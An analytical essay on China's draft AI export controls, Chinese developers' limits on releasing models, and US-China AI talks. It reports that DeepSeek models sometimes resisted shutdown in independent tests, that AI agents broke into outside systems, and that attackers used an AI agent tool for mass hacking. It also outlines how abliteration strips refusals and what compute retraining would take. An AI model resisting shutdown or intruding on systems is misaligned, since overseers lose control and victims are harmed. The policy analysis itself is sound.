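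Neither threshold measures how dangerous a model is. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which was the most capable open model at cyberattacks until K3 appeared, has fewer than two trillion parameters. A small model trained specifically for hacking would also fall below both thresholds, although the entries on malicious code and software flaws might cover it.

The ranking test could cover GLM-5.2, but it could also cover many other models. A note to the draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream Chinese and foreign testing bodies and large industrial platforms. The measures include general performance, specialised abilities, volume of use, training efficiency and safety. ChinaTalk observes that the note names no ranking body and that a top-ten place on a single measure might be enough to trigger the licence requirement. A model could therefore need a licence because it is widely used, efficient to train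 or unusually safe.

In principle, a ranking could test misuse risk better than a fixed threshold, because the few models that are best at hacking add the most risk, whatever their size. A licence requirement for the world's ten best models at hacking would fit that reasoning quite well, whereas a ranking by number of users has a commercial rationale.

Colville uses DeepInfer as an example of how broadly the draft could apply. DeepSeek published this software, which helps models run faster and more cheaply, four days after the announcement. DeepInfer isn't a model, but the draft also covers methods for running a qualifying model faster. DeepInfer supports a DeepSeek model that was then the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. If officials accept OpenRouter's ranking, software like DeepInfer may need a licence. Colville doesn't claim to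 know whether it would, and DeepSeek probably didn't know either.

The remaining licence requirements cover several kinds of advanced agents, designs for AI chips and memory, technology for linking more than 10,000 AI processors, voice recognition, and translation between Chinese and minority languages. Few of them relate closely to the dangers that Americans usually worry about.

### Online services, public models and automatic licences

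MOFCOM answered the most obvious objections in a question-and-answer text published the same day as the draft. The ministry says the core question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The controls would therefore cover installing a restricted model abroad. They would not cover a foreign customer's use of a model through an app, website or programming interface, because the customer receives answers but not the technology. "Lightweight" use on a customer's own device would also fall outside the controls, though MOFCOM has not precisely defined the term.

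The US government had taken the opposite view in its June order on Fable 5, which treated use over the internet as an export. China's position is closer to the one the Harvard Law Review essay defends.

MOFCOM also excludes AI technology that has already entered the public domain, such as through open release or an academic paper. Kimi K3's weights are therefore outside the draft, but any training code that Moonshot has kept private is still covered. Akin reads the exclusion as applying to every AI entry, including the bans. If that's right, a Chinese company could legally export a malware generator that somebody had already published. That would add little risk of misuse, because the file would already be public.

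The exclusion also gives developers a reason to publish large models quickly, as ChinaTalk notes, because models already public when the rule takes effect are exempt. After that, a new model will not yet be in the public domain when its developer first wants to publish it. For such releases, the ministry offers an automatic licence. Its spokesperson listed open release among several kinds of export that would qualify, and described the process as roughly "report and export at once". The licence is available only for restricted technologies, so a developer whose model fell under a ban could not use it.

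Nobody knows how automatic the licence will be, because China has no procedure for automatic technology licences. It has had automatic licences since 2004 for imports of goods it wants to monitor, and those usually take ten working days, according to Colville. MOFCOM has told the South China Morning Post that it would clear open-source filings immediately (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

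The delay would matter less than the discretion given to officials. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights seven working days after announcing the model. Filing on the day of the announcement and waiting ten working days would have delayed publication by only three working days.

Getting an ordinary licence takes two steps, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Before serious negotiations begin, the exporter asks the local commerce bureau for permission to negotiate, and the bureau and the local science authorities have 30 working days to decide. Once the parties have signed a contract, officials have another 15 working days to grant the licence. The two steps can therefore take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations or public holidays.

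An automatic licence would not stop a dangerous release if MOFCOM approves every application without review. The ministry has not said that applicants must test their models for hacking or biological abilities, or show the results to anyone. A developer could apply for a licence and publish the weights the same day. The ministry would then have a record of who had released the model but could not recall it.

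Developers can currently publish models without permission. Under the draft they would still need a licence, even though officials have promised to grant it, and suspending that promise would be easier than writing a new ban. National Law Review makes a similar point about biomedical licences, noting that an automatic approval is still an approval. An official alarmed by a test result could leave an application unanswered while the ministry talked to the company. Colville thinks the two ministries could later use the mechanism to delay, block or steer releases, though he expects that for now they care more about monitoring them.

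### One model, four routes abroad

Suppose a Chinese developer finishes a new model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as many as Kimi K3. The developer used neither core nor important data, and the model isn't good enough at writing malware to fall under the ban. Its weights are still a restricted technology because it has more than two trillion parameters. How the draft treats the model from there depends on how the developer wants to reach customers abroad.

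| Route | What people abroad receive | Treatment under the draft | Registration since 16 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online access to servers in China | Answers | Outside the controls | Probably none |
| Sale of the weights to a foreign company | A private copy for one buyer | Ordinary licence | Required |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Answers | Licence, possibly automatic | Unclear |
| Open publication | A copy for anyone | Automatic licence | Unclear |

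Selling the weights counts as an export even if the developer keeps the intellectual property, because the buyer can run the model without the seller. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say a developer also needs some kind of licence to run the model on its own cloud abroad, because the weights cross the border even though no other company acquires them. MOFCOM considers the risk in this case "relatively controllable", which is reasonable as long as the developer guards its servers well.

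The draft's order of strictness is odd as protection against misuse. The slowest procedure applies to a sale to one named company, which is the easiest transfer to check because officials can investigate the buyer, while the quickest applies to open publication, which makes the weights available to criminals too. The American AI Diffusion rule was also stricter on sales of this kind than on open publication.

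A developer could also avoid the ordinary licence by first publishing a model's weights under an automatic licence. Colville told the South China Morning Post that the rules might delay or prevent partnerships in which foreign cloud companies host the best Chinese open models. That could happen if the cloud company needs the weights before their release, but once they are public, it can download them like anyone else. The ordinary licence would then mainly burden developers that want to keep a model closed and sell private copies, so the draft would in effect slightly favour openness.

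The answer would change if the developer had trained the model on core data, or if officials decided that the model's hacking capabilities put it under the malicious-code ban. In either case, the draft would forbid any transfer of the weights. The developer would have to know before release whether either ban applied, and the draft leaves exporters to judge which entry applies to them.

### Preventing attacks

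MOFCOM justified the draft controls in terms that an advocate of the shared-interest claim could have used. Its spokesperson warned that tools for generating malicious code could threaten China's security and "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. In May, Bessent had also spoken of keeping models from "nonstate actors." The spokesperson added that China wanted to work with other countries, on equal terms, against the spread of dangerous AI technology and the loss of control over it.

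The bans on malicious-code tools and pathogen techniques support this explanation, as does the licence requirement for tools that find software flaws. These entries cover technology based on the harm it could do to people, and they apply regardless of the buyer's country. They are the clearest sign so far that Chinese officials will write restrictions meant to prevent misuse into binding law.

Beijing also gives up almost nothing by forbidding the export of malware generators, since few respectable Chinese companies can have planned to sell them abroad. In the release test, *B* is close to zero, and even a government that saw only a small risk would choose the ban. *B* is high for publishing large general models, but the ministry has promised automatic licences for those. The draft therefore provides little evidence that Beijing would accept a real economic loss to prevent misuse. The malicious-code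 ban would be much stronger evidence if officials applied it to a popular model that a Chinese company wanted to publish.

### Protecting know-how

Most of the AI entries are easier to explain as protection for Chinese technology. Chip designs and methods for linking thousands of processors are useful to a competitor but not to a terrorist. The entry on large models covers source code, checkpoints and training methods, which Chinese developers tend to keep private when they publish weights. ChinaTalk classifies the entries on frontier models, chips and computing clusters as mainly about intellectual property, and those on cyber capabilities and sensitive data as mainly about state security.

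Chinese commentators have stated this purpose openly. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that revising the catalogue can stop other countries from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The same article quotes Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry website, who says that listing AI technologies is a new way to prevent proliferation, so even the state press reports both purposes.

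*China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in the same newspaper, describes Beijing's concern about losing AI companies and their technology. Washington has restricted American investment in Chinese AI since 2023, and the commentary claims that some American funds responded by telling Chinese companies they had invested in to leave China. It mentions a leading video-generation company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its staff and technology to the United States. The registration duty includes a question about foreign control, which makes it well suited to detecting similar moves.

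There are two problems with know-how as the whole explanation. A government determined to keep the technology of its best models at home would not hand out automatic licences for publishing their weights. It would also worry about distillation through the online services that the draft leaves open. The ministry seems to want to protect the methods while letting the finished models circulate. (Xi might not see much point in separating the motives. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which he said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.)

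### Gaining leverage

Many foreign observers think the draft is about bargaining power. Taiwan's United Daily News presented it as retaliation for American chip controls. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times that Beijing was signalling that it would not stand still while relations with the West grew steadier. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing does not currently want to shut off its open models but wants people to know that it can. MOFCOM calls the revision routine and denies that it targets any country.

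The catalogue's history makes the denial hard to accept in full. ChinaTalk describes the recent catalogue as a list of the technologies on which other countries depend most. China has already exploited such dependence. As Colville recalls, it severely disrupted the world's supply of rare earths in 2025 by processing ordinary export licences slowly. The AI draft would likewise let officials delay licences without announcing a ban.

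MOFCOM has also hinted that it would favour members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), promising "more convenience and support" for exports they need. Reserving easier terms for members would make membership more valuable but do little to stop misuse, because criminals can operate from member states too.

Open weights are hard to use as a bargaining tool because China cannot withhold them from one country alone. It can export minerals to Germany and not to the United States, but anyone can download a published model. To deny the next Kimi model to American companies, Beijing would have to stop its publication and allow only private sales to approved customers, which would also hurt the start-ups and governments in poorer countries that it wants to attract. The threat would also cover only future models. China's leverage is greatest over what its companies have not published,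 such as private weights, chip designs and ownership of the companies themselves.

Protecting know-how seems to explain the largest part of the wording, and preventing attacks seems to explain a few important entries. Leverage may have been a purpose or merely a welcome effect, and we can't tell which from the text. We could learn more from how MOFCOM applied a final rule. If it held up a licence because a model had done well on a hacking test, that would suggest it was trying to prevent misuse. Licensing that slowed during a trade dispute and sped up afterwards would clearly indicate that China was using the controls as leverage.

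### Users inside China

Like any export control, the draft covers only what leaves the country. A developer that failed to get a licence could still give the weights to every bank, university and start-up in China, and a Chinese gang that obtained them would face only the ordinary laws against hacking. This is not a flaw if the restriction is meant to keep the models from rivals.

Allowing thousands of Chinese companies to hold a model's weights is a serious defect in a restriction against misuse, even for people outside China. The weights will not stay in the country for long, because one careless or dishonest employee could post them abroad. The export ban would not delay Chinese criminals at all, and it would delay foreign criminals by only a few weeks or months.

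## DeepSeek's release policy and other Chinese developers' limits

The draft export controls would leave users inside China free to hold any model. A developer's own limits can also constrain those users, because a model that is bad at writing malware is as little use to criminals in China as to criminals abroad. Between August and December 2026, five leading Chinese developers announced limits on what they would publish or what their models could do.

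### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk" in the transparency section of its website. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek promises to keep publishing weights but now also describes when it would hold them back.

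DeepSeek first tests what a model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It assesses online access and downloadable weights separately.

It then compares the model with other companies' models and assigns it a level in each of the four risk areas. An L1 model is weaker than the strongest open-weight models, and DeepSeek may publish it once it passes the ordinary assessment. An L2 model equals or beats those open models but is weaker than the world's best.

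Before publishing the weights of an L2 model, DeepSeek must carry out a "red-line analysis", which compares the remaining risk with the most the company will accept. It must also test the model without guardrails and put safeguards in place, preferring those that still work after release. It must consider releasing the model in stages, and an internal ethics committee must approve publication.

L3 covers models that match or exceed the world's best. DeepSeek may not publish their weights unless the red-line analysis shows a margin of safety, which the company must record internally. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

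Testing without guardrails is the most useful of these conditions because it comes closer to what someone with a private copy would have. It may still understate the danger, since 程 mentions no tests of retrained copies.

### Thresholds that move

The boundary between L1 and L2 is a rough test of added risk, because a model weaker than one anyone can download gives attackers little new. DeepSeek also says it will estimate how severe and likely each harm is, how uncertain those estimates are, and what the model contributes, both by itself and cumulatively.

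But the boundary rises whenever any company publishes a stronger model. Suppose DeepSeek judged cyber risk by ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in the Chrome browser, and had a new model that scored 50%. In late July the best open model was Kimi K3, which scored 32%, so DeepSeek's model would have been at L2 and the committee would have had to approve publication. A month later Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) released GLM-5.3, which scores 54.4% by its own account. DeepSeek's model would then have dropped to L1, although it would have been just as useful to a criminal.

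This rule is defensible for a single release, because the criminal could use GLM-5.3 instead. But if every developer followed it, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

The boundary of L3 also moves. If leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months at cyberattacks, as the AI Security Institute estimated in July, few DeepSeek models will reach L3, however dangerous the best models become. A fixed threshold, such as completing a simulated attack on a company network, would avoid this problem. The red-line analysis could provide one, but 程 points out that nobody has settled how to quantify the margin of safety.

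### Who decides and what outsiders learn

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice chairpersons. They come from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company may invite outside experts if it sees a need, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. People who built the model and people who will sell it therefore help decide whether to publish it, and no outsider can veto their decision.

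DeepSeek promises to publish a "model card" with each general-purpose model it releases. The card will confirm that the company followed its policy, summarise the test results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for the release decision. This would be a clear improvement on Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3, which reported no tests for misuse.

DeepSeek still chooses the models for comparison, sets the red lines and judges the margin. It keeps the record of that margin internal, so outsiders will have to rely on the summary. Because the cards accompany releases, DeepSeek could also withhold a model without telling anyone that it had done so or why.

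The policy bars DeepSeek from publishing L3 weights, but DeepSeek may still sell online access to the same model if it judges the risk of doing so acceptable.

### What four other developers did

Z.ai acted first, launching GLM-5.3 through its own products on 14 August and holding back the weights for about two weeks to complete security assessments. It also trained the model to reject malicious tasks, added systems to screen requests, and said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

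My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company had also worked with Chinese security teams to search open-source software, found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, and begun to notify those projects. This resembles the head start that Anthropic gave defenders with Mythos Preview, but two weeks is very little time to repair that many flaws.

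The published model was still capable after the review. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 turned Chrome flaws into complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That difference could easily be due to chance, and Anthropic had refused to put Mythos Preview on general sale in April. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if people think open models are dangerous, but Z.ai had itself advertised how close GLM-5.3 came to Anthropic's restricted models.

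Moonshot instead changed how it trained its model. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and said it had removed cyber-related material from the text and practice tasks used in training. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Nobody has independently verified the scores.

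If they are right, the measures reduced the model's successes by about a tenth. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, whose weights are already public. Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a standard that permits publishing any model weaker than the best closed model.

Tencent, the owner of WeChat, released Hy4 on 4 November. The company kept training material on finding and repairing software flaws but left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. According to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 gave hackers more help and judged that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Tencent promised to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests.

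Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Alibaba unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Alibaba had earlier kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, then returned to publishing its top models before this release.

| Developer and model | Announced | Compared with 16 October | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 63 days before | Weights delayed about two weeks, safeguards added |
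| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | 8 days after | Cyber material removed from training |
| Tencent, Hy4 | 4 November | 19 days after | Offensive cyber material removed from training |
| Alibaba, latest flagship Qwen | By mid-November | Uncertain | Weights withheld |
| DeepSeek, all models | 3 December | 48 days after | Conditions for publishing weights |

### Attacks in 14 countries

The most detailed public case of misuse involves DeepSeek. On 29 October the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a hacking group it links to China had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms. The group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that directs AI agents to probe and break into networks. ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model, according to The Vanguard USA's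 *CrowdStrike* (2026).

CrowdStrike traced the attacks, which ran for 11 days from 17 October, to a single ARTEX controller that it linked to the group's infrastructure. It also recovered transcripts in which a human operator instructed the agents in Chinese, for example to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's software. A CrowdStrike executive said that a hacker working by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

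The number of successful break-ins is less certain than the number of targets. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. It also said they had compromised about 140, but that count includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. Its finding does not show how many of the attacks Vapor Panda, which has been active since 2021, could have carried out with another model or without AI.

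We also do not know whether the group downloaded the model or used it online. If it used DeepSeek's own service, the company could have cut it off, and withholding the weights would not have stopped the attacks. The volume of requests alone might not have exposed the group. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that another DeepSeek model handled 33.6 trillion tokens in one week on OpenRouter. One break-in used about 1.4 billion input tokens, equal to about 0.004% of that traffic.

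This case complicates the shared-interest claim because CrowdStrike's executive described the attackers as a nation-state actor. If that is right, Beijing may have gained from the attacks, and the loss (*L* in the release test) fell on other countries. The case gives Washington a strong reason to worry about Chinese models, but Beijing a much weaker one.

The danger to China itself would come from criminals who copied the method. CrowdStrike expects ARTEX, combined with commercially available models, to let "small teams" attack many targets at once, according to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. The scam operations in Myanmar that target Chinese citizens could also use such a tool.

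### Pressure, profit or concern

Ding and Anderson present the developers' limits as following a series of signals from the Chinese government. The signals they list date from October and November and so cannot explain what Z.ai did in August.

The export draft is also unlikely to have caused the changes in K3.1 Pro. Moonshot would have had eight days to filter its data, train a model with roughly three trillion parameters, and test it against an unfiltered version. Tencent would have had 19 days to do something similar. Both companies probably made their main decisions before the draft appeared, although it may have affected how they announced them.

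Private pressure could have come earlier. Z.ai had attended the commerce ministry's talks by early July, so it knew what officials were considering. The limits also fit the draft well. Tencent dropped training on hacking tools, which come close to the proposed ban on malware generators, but kept training on finding flaws, for which the draft would require only a licence. A developer that removes offensive skills makes it less likely that officials will apply the ban to its model. (Of course, anyone who wanted to help defenders and not attackers would have drawn the line in much the same place.)

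Commercial interest best explains Alibaba's decision. Its latest models already have reduced offensive abilities, according to Ding and Anderson, which should reduce the need to withhold the weights to prevent misuse. Alibaba had also closed Qwen 3.6 before the draft, a decision Webster thought was probably commercial. Delaying its release gave Z.ai about two weeks of exclusive sales, though that seems a small reward if revenue was the purpose.

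The desire to sell access explains Moonshot's and Tencent's choices far less well. Removing hacking material from the training data weakens the model a developer sells online as well as the one it gives away. Moonshot also planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights within eleven days of announcing the model, the same interval as for Kimi K3 in July. A company that wanted to push customers towards its paid service would have waited longer.

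Chinese developers are also concerned about misuse themselves. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. DeepSeek commissioned an evaluation from Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, and promised not to alter or veto the findings, according to Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026). Independent tests by Concordia and another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, found that newer DeepSeek models behaved more safely than older ones but still sometimes resisted attempts to shut them down.

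DeepSeek had quietly evaluated the dangers of its models by September 2025, before the draft, according to unnamed sources cited by Chang and Hsiao in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. It did not publish the results.

Concern about misuse is hard to separate from concern about reputation, which is partly commercial. DeepSeek published its policy five weeks after CrowdStrike named its model, and two days after OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 程, announced that they would slow down to work on security. The draft controls were still pending. Any of these could have prompted the publication, and the dates don't show which did.

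It seems most likely that Moonshot and Tencent set their limits partly out of real worry about hacking and partly to stay ahead of regulation. The government and the companies may also simply want similar things. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) observed in July that open weights had so far suited both China's AI industry and Beijing, but that limits might now be necessary.

Even if Beijing encouraged the cuts, it may not have wanted the skills to disappear. Charles Li of TeamT5, a firm that tracks hacking in the Asia-Pacific region, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees cyber capabilities as strategic assets. Moonshot trained a more capable version of K3.1 Pro for comparison. The Chinese state could ask for that version, even though the public can download only the weaker one.

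### After the download

How long a limit lasts depends on whether the developer taught the model to refuse requests or left it without the skill to fulfill them. Refusals are easy to remove. Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 by "abliteration", a technique that finds the pattern of internal activity behind refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. Kumari reports that the altered model refused less and could still do most of its normal work.

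A missing skill should be harder to restore, because the user has to teach it to the model. GLM-5.3 had kept its hacking skills, so we can infer little from Anthropic's result about how well Moonshot's and Tencent's limits would survive retraining. Xiaojian Li, who founded Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk.

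Computing power would not be much of an obstacle. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4*. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, retraining it on a billion tokens of hacking material would take at most

6 × (7.7 × 10^11) × 10^9 ≈ 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 200 rented chips would finish in about 16 hours. The group would also need good training material, practice exercises and people who could tell whether the training was working. Much of the written material is public, since security students learn from it. A state agency or a capable criminal group could probably do this, but an ordinary criminal probably could not.

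Moonshot's K3.1 Pro still scored 81.0% after the company filtered the cyber material out of its training, presumably because breaking software takes much the same skills as writing it. As models get better at programming, filtering will probably remove a smaller share of their hacking ability. Filtering may work better for biological weapons, because more of the danger comes from specialised knowledge that a model does not need for other work.

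For now, few attackers have reason to retrain K3.1 Pro or Hy4. They can download GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome and which Z.ai can no longer withdraw.

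## US-China talks on AI from Geneva to Shenzhen

DeepSeek and its competitors can set limits only for themselves, while the American and Chinese governments could in principle bind all their developers. Officials from the two countries have discussed the risks of AI since 2023, but nothing they have published so far limits who may use or download a model.

### Three meetings under Biden

Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The White House said the talks were meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI systems, while Beijing only listed AI among several subjects for dialogue.

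American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States had said beforehand that it would not negotiate over its technology controls. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. China also wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for global rules on AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second session before Biden left office.

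Each side wanted a concession the other would not make. China wanted the United States to ease restrictions aimed at rivals, especially its chip controls. The United States complained about misuse of AI, partly by the Chinese government itself, and a shared interest in stopping criminals could not resolve that part of the complaint.

The only substantive result was Biden and Xi's statement on human control of nuclear weapons, made in Lima in November 2024. It concerns how the two countries' militaries use AI and does not cover the models that companies sell or publish. It also includes no way to verify compliance.

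### Beijing in May, Washington in September

The subject returned under Trump in May 2026, when Bessent announced in Beijing that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep models away from non-state actors. He added that Washington could have such discussions "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). A Chinese official could reasonably have wondered whether the talks were meant to preserve that lead.

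The White House left AI out of its list of results from the summit. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths. On the Chinese side, Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records that the two leaders agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) also mentions an agreement, so the White House probably left it out to present the summit as a success for American exporters.

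By July the planned agenda combined the risks of frontier models with the protection of intellectual property, according to Asia Times (2026). The intellectual property item concerns rivalry, and probably referred mainly to distillation. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent later told a House committee that "distillation" of American models was "a polite scientific word for steal". At the same hearing he called for more open models, so that the large laboratories could not capture their regulators. That position would make it awkward for him to ask Beijing to publish fewer open models.

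In the summer, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into outside systems, which gave officials a more concrete problem. Bessent spent the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington discussing a way for the two governments to warn each other of such incidents.

After the visit, each government published a list of results. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to use it, but Beijing kept the old term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026".

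The lists match almost word for word on substance. The two countries will use the dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and they will set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither list mentions non-state actors, model weights or tests before release. The aim Bessent announced in May, the one closest to the shared-interest claim, was no longer in the published text by September, though officials may still have discussed it in private.

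Trump played down even this much that week. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (WBJB's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions*, 2026). Two days later he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He put the American lead at one to two years and said he did not want to open the technology up to China (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On 29 September he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

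### How an incident channel would work

Neither government has said which incidents it would report or what it would tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Several American specialists told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, what the channel would need.

If an American company were testing an AI agent that escaped and shut down a hospital in Chengdu, the company would first have to notice the incident and tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would need rules requiring large AI companies to do this. China's existing rules on reporting serious cybersecurity incidents cover part of this, though it is less clear that a Chinese company would have to report an agent that did damage only abroad.

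Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. A low threshold would produce so many notices that people might stop reading them, but with a threshold based on harm, a warning would arrive only after somebody had been hurt.

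The people who send and receive the notice also need technical expertise, because a diplomat would not know which traffic the hospital should block. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, who could work in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. CAISI, which helped test Kimi K3, is the obvious candidate on the American side.

Finally, the American contact tells their Chinese counterpart what the agent is doing, how to recognise it and whether the company has stopped it. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or something comparably critical, both leaders should be told quickly.

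A useful notice reveals sensitive information. To explain how the agent got in, the Americans may have to disclose an unpatched software flaw or show how capable an unreleased model is. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but would last only if the two sides found a way to protect such information.

The main benefit of notification is that an accident is less likely to look like an attack. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power company's network and think there is a 40% chance that Washington sent it. Suppose Washington would also report 90% of accidents and falsely report 10% of its attacks as accidents. Of 100 such intrusions, 60 would be accidents, and Washington would report 54 of them. The other 40 would be attacks, and Washington would report 4 of them as accidents. If a notice arrives, the chance that the intrusion is an attack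 falls to 4 in 58, or about 7%. If no notice arrives, the chance rises to 36 in 42, or about 86%.

Silence is therefore more alarming once a channel exists. If a company takes a week to notice its runaway agent, the crisis could be worse than it would have been without a channel, unless Beijing allows for slow reporting. This is a good reason to build the domestic part first.

### Notification without restriction

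A government that gives notice has told its rival about a danger. It has not taken the model away from anyone.

| Event | Would the other government get notice? | Who could use the model afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| A test agent escapes and damages a foreign network | Probably, once the developer notices | The same people as before, unless the developer suspends it |
| Criminals attack with a downloaded model | Perhaps, if officials can trace the model | Anyone with a copy |
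| A government's own hackers use a model | No | The same people as before |
| A developer finds a dangerous ability before release | Doubtful, since nothing has happened yet | Nobody outside the company, until it releases the model |

An incident channel is least likely to operate in the third case, when there is still time to keep the model out of criminals' hands. If CrowdStrike is right that a state-linked Chinese group carried out the October attacks with a DeepSeek model, this case has also occurred, and Chinese officials would not have answered a call about it.

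Notification can lead to restriction indirectly. A Chinese regulator who learns that an American model has helped someone attack a water system might examine the next Chinese model of similar ability more closely, though the regulator would not be obliged to act.

The Chinese scholar Liu Chong has proposed going further, with the two countries agreeing on shared terms for AI risks and on responses graded by severity. Shared terms would matter because Chinese officials use "security" so broadly. An American who received a notice of a "serious security risk" might not know whether it concerned a cyberattack or a dispute over chips.

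A warning system with graded responses could also restrict dangerous models if the two sides made restriction one of the responses. They might agree, for example, that a minor failure requires a note between technical staff, a serious one requires an immediate call, and the gravest require the developer to suspend the model. Suspension could work for a closed model, as Anthropic's suspension in June showed, but restrictions on open models would have to apply before release, which would require some joint standard for releases. Neither government has publicly adopted Liu's scheme.

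### Shenzhen

Bessent's remarks before the next summit sounded more ambitious than the September texts. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

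Sharing methods for testing models would help a restriction against misuse more than anything else American officials have proposed in these talks. If Chinese regulators do not yet test models for hacking or biological abilities, American methods would help them estimate the added risk of a release, and they could use the result when deciding whether to grant a licence under the draft export controls. But each government would hesitate to share its best tests, since a good test of hacking ability is useful to anyone training a model to hack.

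Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks. Xinhua reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but no agreement specifically on AI.

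Bessent announced more for the American side on 20 November. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. According to The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he called this one of the trip's main achievements. If Beijing accepts that description, the two countries have extended the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to major operations of any kind. Xi's general phrase about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer.

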